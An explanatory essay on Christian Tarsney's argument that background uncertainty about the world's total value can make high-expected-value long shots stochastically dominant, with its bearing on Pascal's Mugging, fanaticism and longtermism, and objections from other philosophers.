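# Christian Tarsney on stochastic dominance and the epistemic challenge to longtermism

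## Expected value, tiny probabilities and the far future

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescuer can either save one life for sure or take a gamble that saves ten lives with probability 0.5 and nobody otherwise. The sure option has an expected value of 1 life and the gamble has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so a rescuer who maximizes expected value gambles. Few people find this strange, but many balk when the same arithmetic ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 200 trillion lives above saving a hundred people for certain.

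Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has written two connected bodies of work on choices between a sure modest good and a small chance of an enormous one. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020, first posted on arXiv in 2018), he seeks a rule that agrees with expected value in ordinary cases but lets people decline the most extreme gambles. He bases it on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Expected Value, to a Point*, which appears to be a successor to that paper, has been published in *Noûs*. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), he asks whether anyone can foresee effects on the far future well enough for them to outweigh the good that the same money would do now.

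### Two things that "maximize the expectation" can mean

On one reading, which Tarsney calls primitive expectationalism, ethics determines how good each outcome is independently of risk, and a rational person then maximizes expected goodness. If every life counts equally and goodness is proportional to the number of lives saved, this view rules out risk aversion, so a 50 per cent chance of saving ten lives is exactly as good as saving five for certain.

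Standard decision theory makes a weaker claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved representation theorems, which start from coherence conditions on a person's preferences. A typical condition is that if you ought to choose A supposing that some event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, and you can't influence the event, then you ought to choose A. Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some set of numbers, called utilities. The utilities describe the person's choices, and the theorems don't tie them to an independent measure of how good the outcomes are. Tarsney calls this second view axiomatic expectationalism.

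The difference matters because utility must increase when value does, but not necessarily in proportion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill point out that a utilitarian who measures outcomes by total welfare can accept the axioms without agreeing that twice the welfare has twice the utility.

Two made-up utility functions, both consistent with the axioms, show how much freedom this leaves. In the first, saving *n* lives has a utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so each further life adds half as much as the one before. Saving one life has a utility of 0.5, and saving ten has a utility of about 0.999. A rescuer with this function would save one life for certain rather than take a half chance of saving ten, which has an expected utility slightly below 0.5. The same rescuer would prefer a 0.51 chance of saving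 ten lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000, because saving ten already gives nearly the maximum utility. In the second function, each additional life multiplies utility by a thousand, so a rescuer would prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people to saving 1,000 for certain.

Tarsney uses these two lopsided choices to argue that the axiomatic theory is too permissive. Some decision theorists would answer that attitudes to risk about lives are a matter for ethics rather than decision theory. He grants that this may be right, but replies that someone still has to assess those attitudes, "wherever we place it on the disciplinary org chart". A complete account of choice under uncertainty should require the rescuer to take the 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives over the 0.51 chance of saving ten.

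Maximizing expected value does deliver that verdict, but Tarsney thinks it lacks a good argument. The traditional argument appeals to the long run. By the law of large numbers, as a series of independent gambles grows without limit, the probability that an expected value maximizer ends up ahead of someone following any given rival rule approaches 1. But nobody faces an infinite series, and it is unclear why a person with a finite number of choices should care how one would turn out. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao tries to repair the argument by claiming that when we consider the larger series to which each decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer a consistent policy of maximizing expected value. That looks promising for ordinary gambles, but it is harder to see how it helps with extreme ones. A person who takes a million independent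 gambles, each with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of paying off, will still almost certainly win none of them.

### Fanaticism

Tarsney finds expected value maximization too demanding in extreme gambles. Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that for any sure good, a tiny probability of some large enough good is better. If value has no upper limit, anyone who maximizes expected value is a fanatic, because a probability *p*, however small, of a good larger than *d*/*p* has a higher expected value than a sure good of size *d*. The full definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers harms, so a fanatic will accept a certain loss to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently terrible one.

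The standard illustration is Pascal's Mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. Bostrom (2009) tells it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will pay at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal reasonably replies that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

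The mugger then stops offering money. He says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite number of extra days of happy life. Pascal values two happy days exactly twice as much as one, and he assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the mugger both having the powers and keeping his word. The wallet is worth one happy day and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal can expect 100 happy days in return for one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

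The mugger insists that his powers are strictly finite, whereas Pascal's Wager offers an infinite reward in heaven, so refusing to reason about infinities is no defence against him. Tarsney points out how easily another person can exploit an expected value maximizer. To be safe from every such offer, she would need her confidence in a promise to fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows, so that a promise a hundred times grander is at most a hundredth as credible. Pascal's confidence fell roughly this way when he was promised 20,000 livres, but Tarsney thinks it implausible that confidence should do so in general.

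There are two well-known ways to avoid this result. One is to cap utility, as the function 1 − 2⁻ⁿ does. No number of lives has a utility above 1, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving lives adds at most one 10-quadrillionth to expected utility. But a cap implies very odd choices when the numbers are large. With that function, saving seven lives with probability 0.5 is better than saving a billion with probability 0.495. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that every bounded utility function for lives has a similar implication at some number, and adds that a cap is hard to justify morally. Saving a third person matters just as much when two others are already safe, whereas a tenth meal benefits a person less than the first.

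The other approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and the verdicts depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, since a likely outcome can be divided into many unlikely ones. Small risks also add up. A person who ignores every one-in-a-million danger and runs a million independent ones has about a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one.

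There is also a simple, direct argument for fanaticism. Consider two policies for a population of *n* people. Under the lottery policy, one person picked at random is certain to receive a benefit of size 1. Under the all-or-nothing policy, there is a 1-in-*n* chance that everybody receives a slightly larger benefit, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Each person has a 1-in-*n* chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is larger under all-or-nothing, so everyone has reason to prefer it. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain benefit to one person for a chance of benefiting everybody that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The argument needs only the premises that what is better for each person is better overall, that picking the beneficiary at random doesn't change the value of the benefit, and that "better than" is transitive. By itself it establishes a fairly weak form of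 fanaticism, and the strong form requires further premises.

Fanaticism also has problems. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Each possible prize is finite but the expected value is infinite, so an ordinary fanatic values the game above every prize it could yield. Someone with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another series would.

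Tarsney starts from the intuition that it is rationally permissible, but not required, to give up a high probability of doing significant good for a vanishingly small probability of doing astronomical good. He therefore objects to theories that require this choice, which is a milder position than outright hostility to fanaticism.

### Longtermism and existential catastrophe

Choices about the far future are similar in structure to the offers of muggers with magical powers, but they are harder to dismiss. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future. Tarsney limits the claim to most of the choices that people face today, or at least most of the most important ones, and he takes the far future to begin a thousand years from now. What we ought to do, in this sense, depends on the probabilities that our evidence supports, given our limited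 powers of reasoning, and not on how things will turn out.

The case for longtermism begins with how large the future could be. Even if humanity never leaves Earth, it could last some 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If our descendants settle other star systems, even travelling at a small fraction of the speed of light, they could draw on vastly more resources than we can. An existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would eliminate nearly all of this potential, so longtermists often give priority to preventing one.

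Tarsney takes his main example from a calculation that Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom estimated that the civilization descending from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. An act that lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then have an expected value of 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, far more than anyone could be sure of saving by other means. (Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs imply a figure ten billion times larger, but the argument works with either.)

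This choice is Pascalian, meaning that one option has the higher expected value only because of very small probabilities of extreme outcomes. Even if the risk of extinction over the coming century were one in ten, a single donor or researcher would shift it by very little, and so would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Bostrom's calculation also includes another small probability, the 1 per cent chance that the future is as large as he supposes. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) illustrates the resemblance with a new dialogue, in which a stranger in a pub persuades a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger needs no magic because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute probability that an everyday action affects the fate of humanity.

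### Should small probabilities move us, and can we predict anything?

One can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still resist his conclusion by denying that such small probabilities must govern our choices. *Exceeding Expectations* addresses this doubt about decision theory. Another option is to accept that we should maximize expected value but doubt the numbers, because we have too little idea which present actions would make the far future better. Tarsney isolates this epistemic doubt in the *Synthese* paper by granting longtermists their other usual assumptions: precise probabilities, an ethics that aims at the greatest total welfare, and expected value maximization. On questions of fact, however, he generally picks assumptions unfavourable to them.

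G. E. Moore raised the epistemic doubt in 1903, when he wrote that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would rely on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries. Some evidence supports him. Philip Tetlock found that experts often forecast political and economic events poorly, in some contexts little better than chance, and studies that compare shorter with longer horizons find that accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Societies may also be chaotic, as weather is, with tiny differences now producing large ones later. And it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries ahead, except perhaps the founders of some dynasties and family fortunes.

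Most forecasts that researchers call long-term look ten years ahead or somewhat more, and Tarsney knows of no data set with horizons beyond a century. In a note to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he points out that accuracy in Tetlock's results falls towards chance but stays significantly above it. Because the stakes are so large, even a slight ability to predict might be enough, though whether it is enough is a quantitative question.

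Tarsney finds what he calls the control challenge to longtermism much less plausible than the epistemic challenge. The control challenge holds that nothing we can do would change the far future much, however well informed we were. In reply, he imagines a person with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to her. She could write a book of exact instructions for the people and institutions that matter most, and include enough new theorems, scientific discoveries and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. He concludes that she could almost certainly improve the far future, so if the rest of us can't, the reason is our ignorance.

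## How background uncertainty makes some gambles dominant

Tarsney explains stochastic dominance with two tickets for a single toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads. But it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because both tickets are certain to pay at least $0, both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket has any chance of paying $2.

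Almost all decision theorists agree that it is irrational to choose a dominated option, and even the main rivals of expected utility theory, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, rule it out. To see why, suppose we changed the Heads ticket so that it paid its $1 on tails instead. Its chance of paying out would be the same, but now the Tails ticket would be at least as good however the coin landed. The same argument works for other pairs of options if we divide the possibilities into small, equally likely pieces and rearrange them.

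Tarsney's own proposal, the stochastic dominance theory, is much more radical. It holds that an option is rationally permissible, however reckless or timid it looks, if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. He knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski, who defended the view in 2011 on quite different grounds.

Taken by itself, the theory seems far too weak. It lets a rescuer prefer a 0.51 chance of saving ten lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000, one of the choices Tarsney held against axiomatic expectationalism. A commenter on *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, an online explanation of his paper, gives a worse example, a choice between a certain loss of 10 units of value and an even chance of losing 10²⁰ units or nothing. The second option looks plainly irrational, but it has the better chance of avoiding any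 loss, so the first doesn't dominate it. Tarsney answers that real choices are never isolated in this way.

### Adding the rest of the world

Suppose a young investor is choosing a fund for her retirement. The simple payoff of each option is what the shares will be worth when she retires. But she cares about her total wealth, which includes other assets whose future value she doesn't know either. Her uncertainty about those assets is background uncertainty if it doesn't depend on which fund she chooses or how that fund performs. For people who care about the total value in the world, the background is all the value that exists apart from the results of their present choice. Tarsney assumes that total value is the sum of the simple payoff and the background value.

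The background contributes the same unknown amount whichever option we choose, so we can ignore it when we compare expected values. But it matters for dominance, which depends on the probability of reaching each possible total, because the background can change which option is more likely to reach a given total.

The *Layman's Summary* illustrates this with a safe option that makes one person happier and a risky one that has a 10 per cent chance of making 20 people happier. A random whole number from 1 to 19 is then subtracted from the result. The safe option can no longer produce a total above zero, while the risky one still has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The risky option is also more likely to produce a total above −1, since the safe one does so only when the random number is 1, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

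The risky option still doesn't dominate, because its worst possible total is −19 and the safe option's is −18. The same problem arises with any background that has a worst case. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that accepting a gamble that might lose something lowers the worst possible total, so the gamble can't dominate doing nothing. The background must therefore have no lower limit, and its probabilities must not shrink too quickly as the outcomes get worse.

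### The Basic Gamble

In Tarsney's main example, the choice is between doing nothing and the Basic Gamble, which saves two lives with probability 0.5 and causes one death with probability 0.5. He stipulates that only the number of lives matters, so there is no separate objection to causing a death. Without a background payoff, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to yield at least 2 and doing nothing is more likely to yield at least 0.

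The total now includes a background value with probability density β, meaning that the area under β between two amounts is the probability that the background value lies between them. For any total *x*, if the background falls short of *x* by no more than 2, the gamble has a one-half chance of raising the total to at least *x*. If the background reaches *x* with less than 1 to spare, the gamble has a one-half chance of lowering the total below *x*. So the gamble gives the better chance of reaching *x* whenever the background is more likely to lie between *x* − 2 and *x* than between *x* and *x* + 1.

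The first of these intervals is twice as wide as the second, and their combined length is 3. Suppose β never changes by more than a factor of 2 within an interval of that length. Then the density in the wide interval is always at least half the density in the narrow one, so the wide interval contains more probability. Since this is true for every *x*, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

A Laplace distribution shows how little uncertainty this takes. Centred on zero, it has density β(*x*) = (1/(2*b*))e^(−|*x*|/*b*), which falls exponentially on both sides and is more spread out when the scale *b* is larger. Over a distance of 3 lives, the density changes by a factor of at most e^(3/*b*), which is below 2 if *b* is above about 4.3 lives.

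Even less background uncertainty is enough to make the gamble dominant. Mu and colleagues found a tight condition, which for a Laplace background requires *b* to be at least as large as the gamble's "riskiness", the number *R* for which the expected value of e^(−*X*/*R*) equals 1, where *X* is the gamble's payoff. For the Basic Gamble, *R* is about 2.08. A Laplace background with that scale has an interquartile range, the width of its middle half, of just under three lives.

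A normal distribution doesn't work as the background, however wide it is, because its density falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the centre. Far enough out, it changes by more than a factor of 2 within a distance of 3. Tarsney therefore requires the background to have large tails, which means that the proportional rate of change |β′(*x*)|/β(*x*) never exceeds some finite bound. In practice, the density must fall no faster than exponentially at the extremes. Stretching such a background makes its density change more slowly everywhere, and enough stretching will satisfy the factor-of-2 condition.

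### When a higher expected value is enough

The result holds well beyond this one gamble. To compare any options A and B, let Δ(*x*) be the probability that A's simple payoff is at least *x*, minus the probability that B's is. Let Δ⁺ be the positive part of this function and Δ⁻ the size of its negative part. The area under Δ⁺ measures the expected upside of choosing A over B, the area under Δ⁻ measures the expected downside, and the difference between them is the difference in expected value. Finally, let *r* be the largest ratio between the background densities at two points that are no further apart than the range of possible simple payoffs. The Sufficiency Theorem is then:

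If ∫Δ⁺(*x*)d*x* / ∫Δ⁻(*x*)d*x* > *r*, then A stochastically dominates B.

A dominates if the ratio of its expected upside to its expected downside exceeds the largest factor by which the background density can vary across the range of payoffs. The Basic Gamble has an expected upside of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and an expected downside of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so its ratio is 2.

As a large-tailed background is stretched, *r* approaches 1. The option with the higher expected value has a ratio of upside to downside above 1, so it dominates once the background is wide enough, while an option with the lower expected value never does. For a Laplace background whose interquartile range is ten times the range of payoffs, *r* is about 1.15, so A is sure to dominate if its upside is more than about 15 per cent larger than its downside.

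The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the phenomenon independently at about the same time. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that if one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk makes the first dominant. It also shows that adding more independent noise never destroys an existing dominance relation.

Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. Taking the bet dominates refusing it against a suitable background with a standard deviation of $3,525, roughly the risk people face from unemployment or changing house prices. The background they construct is 99 per cent normal, but the dominance depends on its small thick-tailed component. They tailor the background to the gambles, whereas Tarsney's theorem starts from a given background and tests whether one option dominates.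 He proves a second theorem about very small probabilities.

### When no prize is large enough

To compare ordinary gambles with Pascalian ones, Tarsney changes the Basic Gamble. It still has a 0.5 chance of causing one death, but now only a probability *p* of saving two lives, and otherwise nothing happens. He then raises the number of lives saved from two to 2,000. He models the background uncertainty with a Laplace distribution that has 95 per cent of its probability within 500 lives of zero, and so a scale of about 167. He considers this implausibly narrow for anyone who cares about the whole world, and chooses it to show how little uncertainty is needed. He also tries a Cauchy distribution with the same 95 per cent interval but much heavier tails.

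| Prize | Higher expected value if *p* is above | Dominates with Laplace background if *p* is above | Dominates with Cauchy background if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 | 0.009452 |

With the small prize, the gamble needs almost exactly the same probability of success for dominance as for higher expected value. With the large prize and the Laplace background, it must be twelve times as likely to succeed as expected value alone would require. (The paper's formal description of this gamble limits *p* to 0.0005, which must be a slip, since the threshold is higher than that.) Dominance is harder to achieve with the Cauchy background, despite its heavier tails, because the middle half of the distribution spans only about 79 lives, against 231 for the Laplace.

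Increasing the prize further makes almost no difference. With the Laplace background, replacing 2,000 lives with 10⁵² leaves the threshold at 0.0030047, although the gamble now has the higher expected value at any probability above 5 × 10⁻⁵³. The Necessity Theorem explains why some such limit must exist:

If A stochastically dominates B, then maxₓ Δ(*x*) > maxₓ ∫Δ⁻(*x* − *y*)β(*y*)d*y*.

The left side is the most that choosing A can raise the probability of reaching any given simple payoff. The right side is the most that A's downside can lower the probability of reaching some overall total, with the background included. A 0.001 chance of a prize adds at most 0.001 to the left side, whether the prize is 2,000 lives or 10⁵². The right side stays above zero as long as A has some downside compared with B. So if the probability of the prize is low enough, A can't be dominant, however large the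 prize is.

In the example, the right side is about 0.0015, half the probability of the background's most likely one-life-wide interval. The true threshold is twice as high, because the theorem's condition is necessary for dominance but not sufficient.

### A long shot against a sure thing

Suppose we can either save *s* lives for certain or take a gamble that gives an astronomically large prize with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Again consider any total *x*. If the background already reaches *x*, so do both options. If it falls short, the sure thing reaches *x* only when the shortfall is at most *s*, while the long shot reaches *x* whenever it pays off. So the long shot dominates if, for every *x*, *p* is at least the probability that the shortfall is at most *s*, given that there is a shortfall.

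For a Laplace background, that conditional probability is 1 − exp(−*s*/*b*) at every total below the centre and smaller above it. The threshold for an enormous prize is therefore 1 − exp(−*s*/*b*), or about *s*/*b* when *s* is much smaller than *b*. With a scale of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward dominates any sure payoff below about 10.05. For a normal background, the conditional probability approaches 1 as *x* falls, because a background that falls below a very low total is almost certainly within *s* of it. A gamble could then dominate the sure payoff only if it were certain to pay off.

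Tarsney also gives a rougher rule, which puts the threshold at approximately *s* divided by the interquartile range of the background and doesn't require us to know the background's exact shape. Half the probability lies within that range, so some interval of width *s* contains a probability of at least 0.5*s* divided by the range, and common distributions aren't much more concentrated than this. For a Laplace background, the exact threshold is about 1.4 times his estimate, which hardly matters when the quantities involved span dozens of orders of magnitude. If the sure thing saves ten lives and the interquartile range is 10⁹ life equivalents (a life equivalent is the value of saving one typical happy life), the long shot needs a probability of around 10⁻⁸ to dominate.

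The same reasoning applies to the commenter's example. If the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale above about 14.4 units, the certain loss of 10 dominates the even chance of losing 10²⁰, so the stochastic dominance theory rules out the reckless choice. This requires a background with an interquartile range of only about 20 units.

Tarsney applies his rule to a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by 10⁻⁹, where survival would make 10⁵² future lives possible. Dividing 100 by 10⁻⁹ gives 10¹¹, so the long shot is likely to dominate if the interquartile range of our uncertainty about the total value in the universe is significantly greater than 10¹¹ life equivalents. He finds it plausible, though not indisputable, that the range is at least that wide. If so, we are rationally required to choose the long shot, even if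 we distrust expected value reasoning.

If we can lower the risk by only 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain is still 10²² lives, but dominance requires a background interquartile range of about 10³². With a narrower background, neither option dominates and we may choose either. The sure thing can't dominate the long shot as long as the long shot has the higher expected value, so under this theory we never have to turn the long shot down.

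Unlike a policy of ignoring small probabilities, this approach has no fixed cut-off to defend, because the threshold depends on what we would give up and how uncertain we are about the background. The threshold applies to the total probability of all the large prizes, so dividing one outcome into many unlikely ones makes no difference. Someone facing Pascal's mugger may keep his wallet once his confidence in the promise falls below the threshold, even if the promised reward always grows faster than his confidence falls.

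The opposite worry is that a theory meant to free us from Pascalian gambles might still require us to stake 100 lives on a one-in-a-billion chance. Tarsney accepts this implication because he thinks the case against choosing dominated options is far stronger than our intuitions about such gambles. If a long shot turns out to be dominant, he thinks we have discovered an unexpectedly good argument for taking it.

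## Is the background uncertainty real, and should it matter?

Tarsney's results require background uncertainty that is wide, has large tails and doesn't depend on the choice at hand. In *Exceeding Expectations*, he argues that this kind of uncertainty looks unavoidable for anyone who judges her options even partly by the total value of the resulting world. That total includes every being who has lived or will live, on Earth or anywhere else, and she knows very little about most of them.

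### How uncertain we are about the total

Tarsney's case for large tails starts from the limits of our evidence. Nothing anyone has observed favours the hypothesis that the universe contains some enormous amount of value over the hypothesis that it contains one life's worth more, or the reverse, so the two should have nearly the same probability. A normal distribution violates this far from its centre. With a standard deviation of a billion lives, it makes a total of 10¹⁸ about 2.7 times as probable as a total of 10¹⁸ + 1, and no astronomer could justify that difference in probability. Our observations also set no upper limit on the size of the universe, or therefore on the number of inhabited planets.

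Even if someone favours a thin-tailed model of the total, slight doubt about it is enough to give her overall distribution a heavier tail. Her distribution is then a mixture, and far enough out the heaviest tail in the mixture outweighs the rest. Suppose she gives 99 per cent of her credence to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a billion lives, and 1 per cent to a Laplace distribution with a scale of a billion. The combined density never falls proportionally faster than a Laplace distribution with a scale of about 320 million.

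The lower tail of the background is more questionable than the upper one. Dominance needs a background with no worst case, so there must be some chance that the universe is huge and that the lives in it are bad on balance. If a person is sure that existence is good overall, her background has a worst case, and no long shot can dominate a sure good for her. That much confidence would be hard to defend, given how little anyone knows about the welfare of wild animals, let alone beings on other planets.

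Tarsney takes 10⁹ life equivalents as the minimum width of the background uncertainty, which seems cautious. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If we are unsure of the average value of their lives by a hundredth of a life equivalent, we are unsure of the sum by 10⁹, before we count animals, future people or other planets. The argument also doesn't require complete impartiality. Someone who gives distant strangers a thousandth of the weight she gives her neighbours still has background uncertainty a million life equivalents wide.

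Background uncertainty is much smaller for people who care only about a small circle. Take a father who cares only about his three children. The worst that could happen to them is terrible but limited, so his background uncertainty has a lower bound and spans only a few life equivalents. Dominance then rules out very little, and he may be almost as reckless or as timid on their behalf as he likes. Tarsney offers dominance as a general principle "at least" for agents who count total value, and that qualification matters in cases like this. If the father's wilder choices are irrational, we need some other principle to explain why.

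### Why should distant strangers matter?

Even if the background uncertainty is as wide as Tarsney thinks, it can seem absurd that whether we must take a gamble here should depend on creatures in another galaxy whom we can never affect. He answers with a case about a single life, Methuselah's Box. You can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years, but if nothing else affected how long you lived, you could reasonably take the 100. There is also a sealed box, which holds a number drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. You will get that many years on top of whatever you choose, and we can treat a negative number as years of misery.

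The long shot now dominates. The totals that are hardest for it are the very low ones, because the sure thing always adds something and the long shot usually adds nothing. For any total *x* at or below zero, the probability of ending up below *x* is ½e^(*x*/10,000) multiplied by a factor that depends on the option:

- For the sure thing, the factor is e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.990.
- For the long shot, it is 0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.986.

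The long shot therefore gives you a better chance of reaching any given total. The chance of a total above zero, for instance, is about 50.5 per cent with the sure thing and 50.7 per cent with the long shot. The 100 years were attractive because they guaranteed a decent life, but no option guarantees that once the box is included.

This is persuasive about the box, but the years in the box are your own. In moral choices, most of the background belongs to other beings, and a donor may say that she only wants her own gift to do some good. Tarsney rejects that attitude in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). He holds that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make, though we tend to think of a vote, for example, as having a tiny chance of making a huge difference. This matters because someone who judges each act only by its own effects has no background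 to add, so the choice considered in isolation is the one she actually faces.

In the short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) describes a case in which remote beings do seem relevant. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build one starship. There are two possible designs. The first will work only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if another, equally likely theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. If the second is true, we are probably alone. Both designs give humanity the same chance of survival, and no individual has better prospects under one than under the other. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second design, even at some extra cost, because it makes the universe much less likely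 to end up empty.

The example supports the claim that unaffected strangers can be relevant to a choice, but it also shows a limit of Tarsney's theorems. The number of civilizations elsewhere is correlated with whether each design works, so it isn't background uncertainty in his sense. His results don't directly apply when the same unknown fact governs both our success and the rest of the universe.

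### Ancient Egypt and the sealed box

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) and treats sensitivity to remote events as a serious defect in its rivals. Wilkinson argues that, under theories that reject fanaticism, the ranking of our options depends on events our choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Suppose, for example, that utility is capped. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, the world is nearer the cap, so further good adds less utility and a gamble that was worth taking may no longer be. We would then have to learn how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to give to charity.

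The principle behind this complaint is Background Independence, which an online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper states as the requirement that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same outcome to both. Stochastic dominance satisfies it. Adding a known quantity of Egyptian happiness raises every possible total by the same amount, so it neither creates nor destroys dominance. Adding independent uncertainty can create dominance but never reverse it. Wilkinson's complaint, in its original form, therefore doesn't apply to Tarsney's view, because what the Egyptians' lives were actually like doesn't affect the ranking.

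How uncertain we are about their lives can make a difference, though, and a related objection of Wilkinson's has more force here. He objects that rival theories often fail to rank lotteries the way we already know we would rank them if we learned more. Suppose you could open Methuselah's Box before choosing. Whatever number you found, neither option would dominate, so you would be free to take the 100 years. You know this in advance, yet while the box stays shut, you are required to take the long shot.

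This violates a principle called Negative Reflection, which holds that if one option wouldn't be better than another on any answer to some question, then it isn't better now. Giving up the principle is a real drawback, but everyone who accepts stochastic dominance seems to face a similar one. Petra Kosonen's survey of the debate, *Expected Value Fanaticism*, includes one argument that dominance, Negative Reflection and Background Independence together imply fanaticism, and another that dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. If both arguments work, no theory can satisfy all three principles. Tarsney keeps dominance and Background Independence, so Negative Reflection is the one he has to give up. That seems defensible, since the case for dominance is stronger than the case for either of the others.

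### Is avoiding dominated options enough?

The stochastic dominance theory is at its best in the St. Petersburg game. Suppose the game saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. An expected value maximizer would give up any finite number of lives to play, but the stochastic dominance theory can require us to give up only a surprisingly small number. If *G* is the number of lives the game saves and the background uncertainty has a Laplace distribution with scale *b*, the game dominates saving *s* lives for certain only if the expected value of e^(−*G*/*b*) is at most e^(−*s*/*b*). When *b* is a billion, the game meets this condition for *s* up to about 30. Each prize well below a billion adds roughly one life to this limit, there are about 30 such prizes, and the larger ones add almost nothing. Doubling *b* raises the limit by just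 one life.

Dominance can also rank some options that expected value can't. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) compares two gambles, one of which is twice as likely as the other to reach each successive level of payoff. Both have infinite expected value, but the first dominates. Sempere concludes that dominance is a useful backup when expected values fail, a much smaller role than Tarsney gives it. He also notes that if the otherwise inferior gamble is more likely to reach even one modest payoff, neither dominates, although the other may be far better at every higher level.

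Tarsney has a good answer to the gap, since a wide enough Laplace background will restore dominance when the inferior gamble's advantages are limited and the other gamble's are infinite. The proposal to keep expected value as the main rule is harder to answer, because it would rule out reckless choices even for someone with no background uncertainty. But it would not prevent fanaticism, because when a mugger offers a finite number of happy days, the expected values are well defined and the backup rule never applies. Someone who objects to the verdict expected value gives in such cases, and not just to its failure to give one in others, needs to change the main rule.

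Judging options one at a time raises a different problem. Tarsney's book describes a person who prefers a St. Petersburg-like game to each of its possible prizes. She can choose between a good version of the game and a better one, which pays a higher prize for every possible sequence of coin flips. If she chooses the better version, she may swap her prize, after seeing it, for a fresh game played with another coin and slightly poorer than either of the first two. Because she prefers the fresh game to any actual prize, she knows that she will always swap, so choosing the better version would leave her with the poorer game. By her own preferences, she therefore does best to take the good version at the start, although she could have taken the better one and kept the prize.

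The original stochastic dominance theory doesn't force its followers into this, but it allows something worse. A follower may pick the better version, see her prize and swap it for a fresh game whatever it is, since no fixed prize dominates that game. Each step is permissible, yet the plan leaves her with the poorest of the three games. In the book Tarsney adds a requirement on plans that forbids any set of intentions that would yield a dominated prospect however she filled in the details. She must then be prepared to keep some of the prizes. This repair is sensible, but it is needed because avoiding dominated options one by one was not enough.

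The usual definition of dominance can go wrong when some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, gives counterexamples in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Suppose that a career in music and a career in law are both good, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Option B gives an even chance of each. Option A gives an even chance of something slightly better than both and of something dreadful. Both options have a one-half chance of an outcome at least as good as music, and a one-half chance of an outcome at least as good as law. Only A has a chance of the best outcome, and both are certain to be at least as good as the dreadful one. On the usual definition, then, A dominates B, even though only A risks the dreadful outcome, with a probability of one half.

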